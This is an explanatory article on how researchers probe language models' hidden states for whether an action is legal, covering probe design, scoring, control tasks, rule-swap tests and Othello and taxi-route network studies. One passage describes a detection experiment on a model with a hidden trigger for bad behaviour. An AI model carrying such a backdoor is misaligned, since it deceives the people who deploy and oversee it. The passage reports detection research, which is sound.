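# How instruction-tuned language models internally represent which actions are allowed

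## What a legality probe measures

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its billions of numerical weights until it predicts text well. Nobody programs in the rules of chess or a company's access policy, so whatever the model computes about rules is in those weights and the intermediate numbers they produce. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of those intermediate numbers. One of its narrower questions is whether, when a prompt sets out a game, a puzzle or a list of access rights and then names an action, the numbers differ depending on whether the rules allow that action.

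Researchers usually study what a model represents by training a probe, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's internal representations. A legality probe predicts whether an action is legal. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for instance, trains one on the hidden layers of a network that has learned the board game Othello. High scores are fairly easy to get but much harder to interpret, because legal actions tend to differ from illegal ones in many ways besides being legal.

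### Hidden states and instruction tuning

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list that belongs to one token at one layer is the hidden state, or activation, and it typically holds some thousands of numbers. Layers do not overwrite it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic, each layer adds two terms to what it receives:

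new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The hidden state at layer 20 is the token's initial list of numbers plus everything that twenty layers have added to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the numbers of a single token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates attention with the word "bank". The word's initial list carries no context, and attention to nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" moves it towards the sense of a riverbank.

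At the words "move the bishop to c4", the initial lists reflect only those words. Information about the board position, or about an unusual rule stated two paragraphs earlier, has to come through attention, which in these models cannot draw on later text. If the prompt states the rule after the action, the hidden states at the action's words cannot contain it, so a probe there will fail even if the model represents the rule correctly further on.

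Most of the methods below assume that a property such as legality corresponds to a direction, a vector in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and distinguish a strong version, in which all concepts are represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. Successful linear probes and steering experiments support the weak version. Some concepts are known not to be represented linearly, so a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing.

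A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and answer as an assistant. This training changes the weights, and with them the hidden states. The input format also changes, with special markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's. Researchers often record hidden states at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a search over these positions, and over layers, for the direction that best controls whether a model refuses a request.

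Some experiments add another round of training before probing. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tune the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights on thousands of puzzle solutions, then probe it. Their findings are about the fine-tuned model and should not be read as facts about the instruction-tuned model it started from.

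### Allowed, possible, likely, clever, right

Suppose a driver is stopped at a red light with nobody on the crossing road. Driving on is physically possible, but the traffic code forbids it. It is also unlikely, since most drivers wait. It is the better strategy for someone who cares only about arriving early, and many people would call it morally acceptable if the passenger were bleeding badly. Whether an action is allowed is therefore a different question from whether it is possible, likely, good strategy or morally acceptable, and the answers to all five can differ.

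In training data, legal actions are mostly also the predictable ones. Records of games contain far more legal moves than illegal ones, and people who write about offices seldom describe an intern stealing from the payroll account. A probe will use whatever separates the examples labelled "legal" from those labelled "illegal". If the legal examples are also more predictable, the probe can separate them by predictability, and labelling its output "legal" will be misleading. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the same difficulty for a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature might represent bridges or famous landmarks in general, and ruling this out requires checking that its strongest responses come only from mentions of that bridge.

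English makes it easier to confuse what is allowed with what is likely. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences about duties with sentences about knowledge, which use the same verbs. For example, "She must leave" can state an obligation or a confident guess. The two kinds of sentence also support many of the same inferences, so a model could learn one pattern for both.

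Emami and colleagues cite evidence from board games that training on optimal play encourages models to represent good moves and neglect the other legal ones. They therefore fine-tune some of their models on random valid actions. A probe on a model trained on expert games may well detect whether an expert would play a move rather than whether the move is legal.

Philosophers also distinguish constitutive rules, which define the possible actions in an activity, from regulative rules, which restrict actions that people can take anyway. The rules of chess are constitutive, so pushing a bishop straight up the board is not a chess move, and a chess program will reject it. An office policy against opening personnel files is regulative, because an employee can still open a file, and doing so violates the policy. Much of the experimental material uses constitutive rules. In Blocksworld, one of the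 puzzles that Emami and colleagues use, an arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. An action that fails this test is "invalid" and has no outcome within the puzzle. A probe for validity in Blocksworld is therefore closer to a probe for what can happen than to one for what somebody may do.

### Permitted, and by what default

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with the permitted, the forbidden and the obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists these among its basic notions, and the entry's formal supplement, *Deontic Wffs*, defines them all from obligation. Write OB(A) for "A is obligatory". Then:

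- A is permissible when OB(not-A) is false, that is, when refraining from A is not obligatory.
- A is impermissible when OB(not-A) is true.
- A is omissible when OB(A) is false.
- A is optional when it is both permissible and omissible.

Under these definitions, every action is either permissible or impermissible, which suits a classifier with two outputs. But permissible actions include obligatory ones, as in standard deontic logic. A chess player in check with only one legal move must make it, yet a legal/illegal probe gives that move the same label as a move freely chosen from thirty legal ones.

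The formula counts an action as permitted if no rule prohibits it. In ordinary life and in computer systems, permission can also mean that an authority has expressly allowed something. A park sign that bans dogs doesn't stop anyone from flying a kite, but a file server with a list of authorised readers locks out anyone who isn't on the list. The two conceptions usually agree about actions that some rule mentions. An action that no rule mentions is labelled "permitted" under the park's default and "forbidden" under the server's. Whoever labels the examples has to choose the default in advance, and the prompt has to include it. Otherwise, the probe will be graded against a convention that the model was never given.

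Formal logic and everyday speech also differ on permissions that offer a choice. Ozeki and colleagues give the example "You may eat an apple or a banana", from which most people conclude that they may eat an apple, but standard deontic logic does not license that inference. They also found that even the best of the models they tested often handled elementary steps inconsistently, such as the one from "obligatory" to "permitted". So the wording of a permission may affect a model's behaviour even when the logical content stays the same, and a set of prompts that always uses "permitted" tests only one wording.

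### Building the probe

Each example pairs a state with a candidate action. The state might be a board position, an arrangement of blocks, or a list of users and their rights. A program that implements the rules labels each pair 1 if the action is legal and 0 if it is illegal.

Emami and colleagues describe a way to produce many such pairs. They first have the model write a full solution to a puzzle. They then pick a random step in the solution and list every possible next action at that step, both valid and invalid. They append each action separately to the partial solution and run the model on the result. At each layer, they average the hidden states over all the action's tokens, including the opening and closing brackets, which gives one vector per layer for each action.

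Researchers can average the vectors over the action's tokens or record only the vector at the last token of the prompt. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) treats how to reduce many token vectors to one as one of two design decisions in any such measurement, along with how to turn labelled vectors into a direction. If the prompt stops before any action appears, as in a list of moves so far, researchers can train a probe with a separate output for every action that might come next.

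The most common probe is logistic regression. For a hidden state h it computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and b is a single number that shifts the threshold. The estimated probability that the action is legal is p. A score of 0 inside the bracket gives p = 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b so that legal examples get a high p and illegal ones a low p, but it doesn't change the language model. Emami and colleagues fit one such probe per layer, which also shows the layer at which a probe can first distinguish legal actions from illegal ones.

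The next step is to test the probe on examples left out of training. This is necessary because w may have 4,000 entries and the training set only 1,000 examples. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of the data, including a random one.

A simpler way to get a direction needs no fitting. Take the average hidden state of the legal examples and subtract the average of the illegal ones:

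v = mean(h, legal) − mean(h, illegal)

The score of a new example is then v·h. Because the method estimates only two averages, it has little capacity to memorise individual examples. But v includes every average difference between the groups, so if the legal actions have shorter names, v partly reflects name length.

A high score with this method can establish little about what a probe measures. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The researchers built a direction from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. This direction separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.) The researchers attributed this result to the two kinds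 of input lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A legality direction may also score well because its inputs are easy to separate.

None of this shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Barez and colleagues stress that a hidden state can carry information that no later layer uses. Researchers can test for use by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state h while the model runs (h + αv) and checking whether the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz cite an example in which researchers turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model described its own physical form as the bridge. To test legality, one would push the hidden state at an illegal action towards "legal" and see whether the model becomes more likely to choose that action.

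Steering can also remove a direction, by subtracting from h its component along w. If behaviour then gets worse, the information along w probably mattered. If behaviour doesn't change, the information may still matter, because the model may also encode it elsewhere. Moving h along w may change several other features at once, so a resulting change in behaviour doesn't prove that the legality information alone caused it.

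A sparse autoencoder is an additional network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set, with a penalty for using many at once. Researchers then inspect the features for one that is active on, say, legal moves. Barez and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders best suited to discovering which features exist, and linear probes more direct when the concept is known in advance, as it is here.

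### Scoring when legal actions are rare

In most states, illegal actions far outnumber legal ones. Emami and colleagues report that invalid actions often make up more than 90% of their labels. Plain accuracy is therefore nearly useless, because a probe that labels every action invalid would often score above 90%.

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate actions, of which 100 are legal. The probe marks 120 as legal, and 80 of these really are.

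| | Probe's output: legal | Probe's output: illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Illegal (900) | 40 | 860 |

The probe classifies 80 + 860 = 940 actions correctly, an accuracy of 94%. A classifier that labels every action illegal reaches 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on legal actions (80%) and on illegal actions (95.6%). The probe's balanced accuracy is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for the classifier that labels everything illegal.

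F1 measures how well the probe identifies the rare class, legal actions. Precision is the share of actions marked legal that are legal, 80/120 = 0.67. Recall is the share of legal actions that the probe found, 80/100 = 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. A classifier that always answers "illegal" finds no legal actions and gets an F1 of 0, which is the reason Emami and colleagues give for preferring F1. The baseline to beat is higher, though, because always answering "legal" gives a precision of 0.1, a recall of 1, and an F1 of 0.18.

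F1 also depends on the share of legal actions in the test set. If the same probe, with the same success rate in each group, is tested on 500 legal and 500 illegal actions, its F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.87. Two studies with different shares of legal actions therefore can't be compared on F1 alone. AUROC and balanced accuracy don't depend on this share, and AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. However, AUROC can be high even when a usable threshold lets through many false positives.

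### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. The language model can help with this second task only by identifying the word, so any success comes from the probe memorising the tags.

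A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real and random scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more flexible one, and this difference is much of the reason for keeping legality probes linear. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

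*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out a weakness in the control. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but random tagging gives it one fixed tag, so the ideal solution to the control task is pure memorisation. Legality varies with context even more than parts of speech do. Giving each move one random label tests whether the probe memorises the names of moves, but not whether it relies on how often each move is legal.

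*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate successful from failed hidden states. A probe could do well at this by inferring a state's position in the sequence and using the success rate typical of that position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for legality would shuffle the labels of each action among the states in which it occurs. A move that is legal 70% of the time would stay legal 70% of the time, so a probe trained on the real labels could beat the control only by using information about the state.

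An input baseline is a classifier that gets only the words or visible features of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses the same type of classifier as its probe, but with simple text statistics instead of hidden states: counts of single words, counts of words and adjacent word pairs, short sequences of letters, or the length of the prompt. The letter sequences did best, so they became the baseline for judging the probe.

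Such a baseline explains more for some properties than for others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an activation-based score reached 0.97, plausibly because counting words fails on phrases like "not bad". For toxicity, word counts alone reached 0.904 with about 5,000 training labels but 0.836 with 500, so training an input baseline on too few labels makes a probe look better than it is.

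*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tests a distinction close to legality. Its probes separate legal boards from boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, scoring a perfect 1.00 at every layer. The paper attributes part of this result to surface differences in counts. A perfect score at every layer is a reason for caution, because a distinction that the model had to work out would more naturally appear only after some layers.

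If one board position yields forty candidate moves, a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe is tested on a position it has already seen. Holding out whole states prevents this, and holding out whole actions, rules or games makes the test even harder. Barez and colleagues also advise comparing with probes on random representations, such as those of an untrained network.

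### Swapping the rule

A test can pair two rules with two actions so that each action is legal under only one of the rules, and individual words then don't predict legality. In a card game, the rules could be "Play only red cards" and "Play only black cards", and the actions could be playing the seven of hearts and playing the seven of clubs. The player holds both cards, so both actions are possible under either rule.

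| | Rule 1 in force | Rule 2 in force |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | legal | illegal |
| Action B | illegal | legal |

When all four combinations of action and rule are equally frequent, you need to know both to determine whether the action is legal. Knowing only the action doesn't help, because the seven of hearts is legal half the time. Knowing only the rule doesn't help either, because each rule allows one of the two actions.

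A linear classifier cannot separate legal from illegal cases if action A is legal only under rule 1, action B is legal only under rule 2, and the hidden state merely stores the rule and the action separately. Any linear score is then a sum, f(rule) + g(action). The scores of the two legal cases add up to f(1) + g(A) + f(2) + g(B), and those of the two illegal cases add up to f(1) + g(B) + f(2) + g(A), which is the same total. No threshold can therefore have both legal cases above it and both illegal cases below it. A classifier that counts single words fails for the same reason, since its score is a sum over words.

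Such a classifier can get at most three of the four cells right, so an accuracy of 75% in this design is not evidence that the model represents legality. AUROC is stricter here. Such a classifier scores exactly 0.5, because among the four ways to pair a legal cell with an illegal one, each pair it ranks correctly is matched by one it ranks incorrectly.

A linear probe can only add, so when it succeeds, the hidden state must contain something that depends on the rule and the action jointly, and the model's layers must have combined them. The probe needs to be linear because a probe with hidden layers could combine the rule and the action itself. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between properties that a probe can compute from a representation and properties that the representation encodes.

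The probe's success is still only suggestive. Transformer layers mix their inputs in nonlinear ways whether or not the mixture is useful, and some of the thousands of numbers they produce may happen to reflect this particular pair of rules and cards. Testing on rules and actions absent from the training data, and on an untrained network, guards against this. Varying the phrasing also helps, because probes depend heavily on the prompts used to train them.

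A subtler worry is that the probe may detect whether the action matches the words of the rule, since hearts go with "red" and clubs with "black". Such a match depends on both the action and the rule, as legality does, but it doesn't determine whether the action is allowed. Negative rules can distinguish the two. Under "Never play a red card", the seven of hearts still matches the rule's wording but is illegal. Changing from a rule that requires red cards to this one should therefore move the card to the opposite side of the probe's direction if the probe tracks legality, but not if it tracks word matching.

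Likelihood is a harder confound to remove. Under both rule 1 and rule 2, an instruction-tuned model that follows the rule will give the legal card a higher probability of being its next output. Swapping the rule therefore changes the model's prediction along with which card is legal, so a probe that detects only what the model is about to output will get a perfect score on the test. To distinguish legality from likelihood, an experiment has to include legal actions that the model is unlikely to choose and illegal ones that it is likely to choose.

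## Othello networks: legal moves and kinds of rule violation

Much of the evidence on how a network represents legality comes from Othello, a board game with few rules but far too many possible games to memorise. Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, starting with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5 (letters for columns, numbers for rows). Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square where it flanks one or more of the opponent's discs, meaning that they lie in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The flanked discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who can't flank anything passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

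Suppose Black opens with D3. The new disc and the black disc on D5 flank the white disc on D4, which turns black. White moves next and has only one disc, on E5. The table shows the middle of the board, with each empty square labelled for White according to the classes in *From States to Dynamics*.

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | legal | black disc | legal | R2 |
| **4** | R2 | black disc | black disc | R2 |
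| **5** | legal | black disc | white disc | R3 |
| **6** | R2 | R2 | R3 | R3 |

- C5 is legal, because it flanks the black disc on D5 against the white one on E5.
- D3 violates R1, which requires an empty square.
- C4 violates R2, the flanking rule. It touches three black discs, but no line through them ends in a white disc.
- F5 violates R3, the rule about turns. Black could play there and flank E5, but it's White's move.

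A move in these experiments is only the name of a square, and "F5" doesn't indicate who is playing it. Playing out of turn (R3) therefore means choosing a square where the player to move flips nothing but the opponent would have flipped something, which is why the paper calls R3 a subclass of R2, failing to flank. All three rules are also constitutive, meaning that they define what counts as a move, so "illegal" here is closer to "impossible" than to "forbidden". For example, a white disc on C4 at this point would not count as a move in Othello.

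### Recovering the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network, OthelloGPT, receives a game as a list of squares and predicts the next square, without being given the board or the rules. On games outside the training set, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any game that opens with C4, which removes a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

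Probes trained to read each square (black, white or empty) from the hidden states test whether the network keeps track of the position. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Most of that improvement must come from what the trained network computes, rather than from the probe working out the board itself, because the same kind of probe still got about 25% of the squares wrong on an untrained network.

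They also tested whether the network uses this board. They adjusted the hidden states until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.22 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.23 without the edit. The edits worked about equally well for boards that no legal game can reach (0.18 errors with the edit, 1.76 without). This is good evidence that the predictions depend on a represented position and not just on familiar sequences of moves.

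*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe can read the board accurately when each square is labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. With these labels, the probe was right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. Colour, the harder label, depends jointly on two things, as in the card game of the previous section. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. The network has little need for absolute colours, since flanking only requires knowing which discs belong to the player to move.

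A linear code also makes editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the hidden state at every layer. This reduced average errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the more elaborate earlier method (0.12).

Some of the board is easy to guess from the move list, though, because a square stays occupied once somebody has played there, and many discs still have their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses this objection with baselines computed from the input without simulating any flips. The fullest baseline records whether anyone has played on a square, whether that was the player to move or the opponent, and how many moves ago. This describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped. The paper concludes that the case that the network represents the board is strongest for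 the relative encoding, which Nanda and colleagues used.

### From the board to the legal moves

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for the step between representing the board and representing which moves are legal. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron in the MLP layers to predict the neuron's activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that it flipped. A typical rule is the flanking rule for one square in one direction, where the neuron fires when the square is empty, the next one along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own disc.

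In layer 5 (counting from zero), trees of this kind explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the probability of a move that was legal through that pattern fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when the same square was legal through a different pattern. The neurons therefore help the network identify moves that are legal through their specific pattern, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms must be involved.

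Nanda and colleagues had already found a hint of a shortcut. From about move 30, the network often computes the correct set of legal moves before the layer where the complete board becomes readable. They suggest that a simpler calculation may be enough late in the game, when most of the board is full and an empty square is increasingly likely to be legal. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use the shortcut alongside that representation.

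To make its predictions, the network has to determine separately whether each of 60 squares is a legal move, and it appears to do this by combining many small detectors. It is therefore not obvious that the network also has a single "legal" direction, the more general representation that a probe for all squares at once is meant to detect.

### Probes for legality and for the broken rule

*From States to Dynamics* looks for this in the network that Li and colleagues trained on random play. The network rarely breaks the rules on its own. Of 1,000 games generated by sampling each move from its predictions, 885 were legal from start to finish.

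Because natural violations are rare, the researchers made their own. At nearly every move of 800 games, they replaced the played move with illegal ones, drawn at random from the squares where a move would break a given rule. The legal move and its replacements follow the same sequence, so the examples differ only in the last square. The researchers recorded the hidden state at that square after layer 5 and fitted two logistic regressions. One separates legal from illegal moves, and the other classifies moves as legal, R1, R2 or R3. No game appeared in both the training and test sets.

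On the test games, the two-way probe classified 89.0% of moves correctly, against 50% for guessing, since half the examples were legal. Its AUROC was 0.942. The four-way probe found the right class 77.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. AUROC was highest for separating legal moves from all illegal moves together and lowest for separating them from R1 violations. R1 also had the lowest F1 in the four-way probe, at 0.64, compared with an average of 0.77 over the four classes.

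It's odd that the probe struggles with R1 in particular. A square never becomes empty again in Othello, so an R1 violation is a move to a square that already appears in the move list, and a few lines of code could detect it without checking for flanking. The network also has information about which squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. But to detect a violation, the network would also have to compare the latest move with the occupied squares, and training never rewarded this because no training game repeated a square. This may be why the probe struggles, although the paper doesn't test that explanation.

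One of the controls is quite convincing. In a further evaluation on 500 games, the researchers compared illegal replacements with legal ones, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that a game was altered. When they compared two legal replacements, the AUROC was 0.49, which is chance. However, they don't report a classifier that gets only the square and the move number. Such a classifier would have some success, because a corner, for example, is never a legal opening move. How close it would come to 0.942 is unknown.

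The paper also compares the probes' directions. The legal direction, taken from the four-way probe, and the illegal direction, taken from the two-way probe, have a cosine of −0.83, where −1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.035 in size, so this value is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, in a single two-way probe the two directions would be opposite by definition, because a move scored as more illegal is automatically scored as less legal. The cosine therefore measures how far two probes with related labels agree about the same hidden states. It does not show that the network has separate representations of "legal" and "illegal" that happen to oppose each other.

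The directions for the three kinds of violation all have negative cosines with one another, which calls for similar caution because this is partly a result of how the directions are computed. The researchers subtract the average of the four class vectors from each one, so the four results add up to zero and must point away from each other on average. The researchers instead explain the negative cosines by the classes being mutually exclusive. The accuracy of the four-way probe on new games is stronger evidence that the network distinguishes the violations.

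### Detecting a violation from the length of a step

Both probes need labelled violations. The same paper proposes a detector that doesn't, based on how far the hidden state moves when the network receives the next square. Write z(t) for the hidden state at move t. The detector computes:

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

g(t) = −(d(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

S(t) = √2 × (average of g over moves t to t+3 − average of g over moves t−4 to t−1)

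Here d(t) is the length of the step, and μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of that length at the same move number in legal games. Suppose steps at move 20 have a mean length of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A step of length 7 then gives g = 1.5, because the minus sign gives short steps a high score. S(t) is large if the steps from move t onwards are unusually short compared with those just before. S(t) includes three later moves, so it can't flag a violation when it happens.

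S(t) distinguishes illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68, and works better for R2 violations (0.76) than for R1 (0.60). Its distributions for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the detector catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. If 10 out of 1,000 moves were illegal, it would flag about 7 of them and about 314 legal moves, so nearly all of its alarms would be false.

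Illegal moves that flip no discs might produce short steps because they change less of the board as the network represents it. A legal move always flips at least one disc, and Nanda and colleagues found that the network linearly represents which discs have just flipped. If so, the detector is responding to missing flips, which accompany illegality in Othello but have no equivalent in most other rule systems. This explanation fits R2 well but R1 badly, since playing on an occupied square should change even less.

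Sparse autoencoders improved the detector somewhat. The researchers compared eight designs, each with 8,192 features, and computed the step length in those features instead of in the hidden state's 512 numbers. Several designs did better than the original hidden state. The best scored about 0.75. It was a gated autoencoder, in which one part determines whether a feature is active and another determines how strongly. The researchers chose it using the same 500 games they scored it on, so 0.75 is probably slightly too high. The score is still well below those of the supervised probes, so most of the information about legality lies in the direction the hidden state moves rather than the distance.

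None of these experiments shows that the network uses the legality direction, and the researchers leave steering tests to future work. The successful edits in Othello have changed the network's representation of the board, which in turn changed the set of legal moves.

### Two sets of rules on one board

If the training data contain only one game, researchers cannot tell a representation of "legal" from a representation of "legal in standard Othello". Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of the same size on equal mixtures of two games. One variant, NoMidFlip, has the same condition for a legal move as standard Othello, but only the two outermost discs of a flanked line flip. If Black flanks three white discs, the middle one stays white. After such a move, the two games have different boards and often different legal moves, even though the same moves have been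 played in both.

The other variant, DelFlank, differs more from the original. The starting discs are spread out, a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs, and flanked discs disappear from the board. The input doesn't name the game, so the network has to infer from the moves which rules apply. This setup is similar to the rule-swap design described earlier, except that the rule is never stated.

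The networks represent the boards of both games in much the same way. Chawla and colleagues trained a linear board probe for each game and compared the probe directions. For standard Othello and NoMidFlip, the cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For standard Othello and DelFlank, it was about 0.67, but it rose above 0.90 in most layers after a rotation aligned the two sets of directions. Random directions aligned in the same way reach 0.68.

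The more important test used a probe from one game to edit the network's representation of the board in another. While the network processed a game of the variant, the researchers added the standard game's direction for a square to its activations, then checked the predicted moves against the altered board. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the variant's own probe, even for DelFlank. The researchers applied each edit to all eight layers at once, so the result doesn't show which layers matter.

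Chawla and colleagues, who number the layers from 1 to 8, probed for which game is in progress in the mixture of standard Othello and NoMidFlip. In layers 1 to 4, the probe did no better than a classifier given only the list of moves, but from layer 5 onwards it was about 90% accurate. They traced most of this signal to the MLP of layer 4, whose output is large for squares where the two games imply different discs and close to zero elsewhere. A single attention head in layer 5 then makes the signal available to the rest of the network.

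Adding the direction for NoMidFlip at layer 5 made the network predict more moves that fit NoMidFlip, while the board probe's output hardly changed. The same edit had little effect in layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8. These results suggest that the network builds a board representation shared across games in the early layers, identifies the game around layers 4 and 5, and then computes that game's legal moves. That order agrees reasonably well with Singh and colleagues, who found the neurons for legal moves mainly in the sixth and seventh layers of their eight-layer network.

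An edit to the whole circuit had a larger effect. Chawla and colleagues used move lists that fit both games and looked at the moves that only one of the games allows. Of the probability the network gave to these moves, the share on moves legal in standard Othello was 48% without an edit, 68% after steering towards standard Othello and 1% after steering towards NoMidFlip. Steering another head in the same layer changed nothing. The two games share a standard of legality but differ in which discs flip, so the edit switches the network between two versions of the board.

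DelFlank does have its own rules for legal moves, and the network behaved differently on it. Random play in DelFlank soon produces a move that standard Othello prohibits. Of 20 million DelFlank training games, the researchers expect about 19,500 to fit both rule sets at move 5 and only 19 at move 10. A longer sequence that fits both is therefore almost certainly from standard Othello. On such sequences, a probe for the DelFlank board classified only 67% of squares correctly at layer 5, compared with 99% for the standard board. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 5 had no effect, but steering at layers 2 and 3 brought back many of the moves DelFlank allows and partly restored its board.

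These sequences are a rare case in which moves can be legal but unlikely. Every move so far has been legal in DelFlank, and many of the moves that DelFlank allows next are impossible in standard Othello. Those moves are still legal in DelFlank, but DelFlank has become very unlikely to be the game in progress, and the network largely stops representing them. That is right for a network trained to predict. It also suggests that what such a network represents as allowed depends on how probable the rules are, as well as on what they permit. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and always on equal mixtures, so it's unclear how the result would change if one game were much rarer than the other.

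### Legal turns in Manhattan

A network trained on taxi routes gives similar results. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a 48-layer transformer that receives an origin, a destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. It was trained on random walks through Manhattan's street map. A turn is legal if the map has a street for it.

The researchers averaged the network's hidden states at each intersection over many rides. They trained a linear probe on 80% of the intersections and tested it on the rest, where it identified the legal turns with an F1 of 0.989 at layer 18. Because the test intersections were not in the training set, the probe could not rely on memorizing the legal turns at each one. But averaging removes the noise of individual rides, so the F1 describes how the network represents an intersection in general, not how well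 a probe would do at a given moment in a ride. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same scores they report.

This noise can lead to illegal turns. The network made an illegal turn in 8.5% of a set of rides with unusually distant destinations. Beckmann and colleagues found that the signal for the current intersection was often weak in these rides. Signals for other intersections then promoted turns that were legal there but not at the taxi's real location, which caused most of the errors. When the researchers reinforced the correct signal after every move, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell to 2.7%.

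The taxi network also separates legal turns from useful ones, which OthelloGPT can't do because its training games have no strategy. Its hidden states contain a "goal compass", a two-dimensional representation of the direction to the destination. Removing it reduced successful arrivals from 94% to 23% on the longest routes tested, but over 99% of turns remained legal. So at least in this network, keeping turns legal doesn't depend on the goal compass.

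### When legal and predicted are the same thing

In random play, each of the K legal moves in a position is equally likely, so a perfect prediction for OthelloGPT gives every legal move a probability of 1/K and every other square zero. Random play doesn't favor better or more popular moves, so a probe can't mistake a clever move for a legal one. But the legal moves are also exactly the moves that the network has learned to predict, so a representation of one set could be mistaken for a representation of the other.

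The legality probes in *From States to Dynamics* avoid the simplest version of this problem because they read the hidden state after the network has received the move, not while it is predicting the move. Another version remains because the network's training games contained no illegal moves, so every illegal example is also an unfamiliar kind of input. A probe that detected unfamiliar input would classify these examples just as well as one that detected broken rules.

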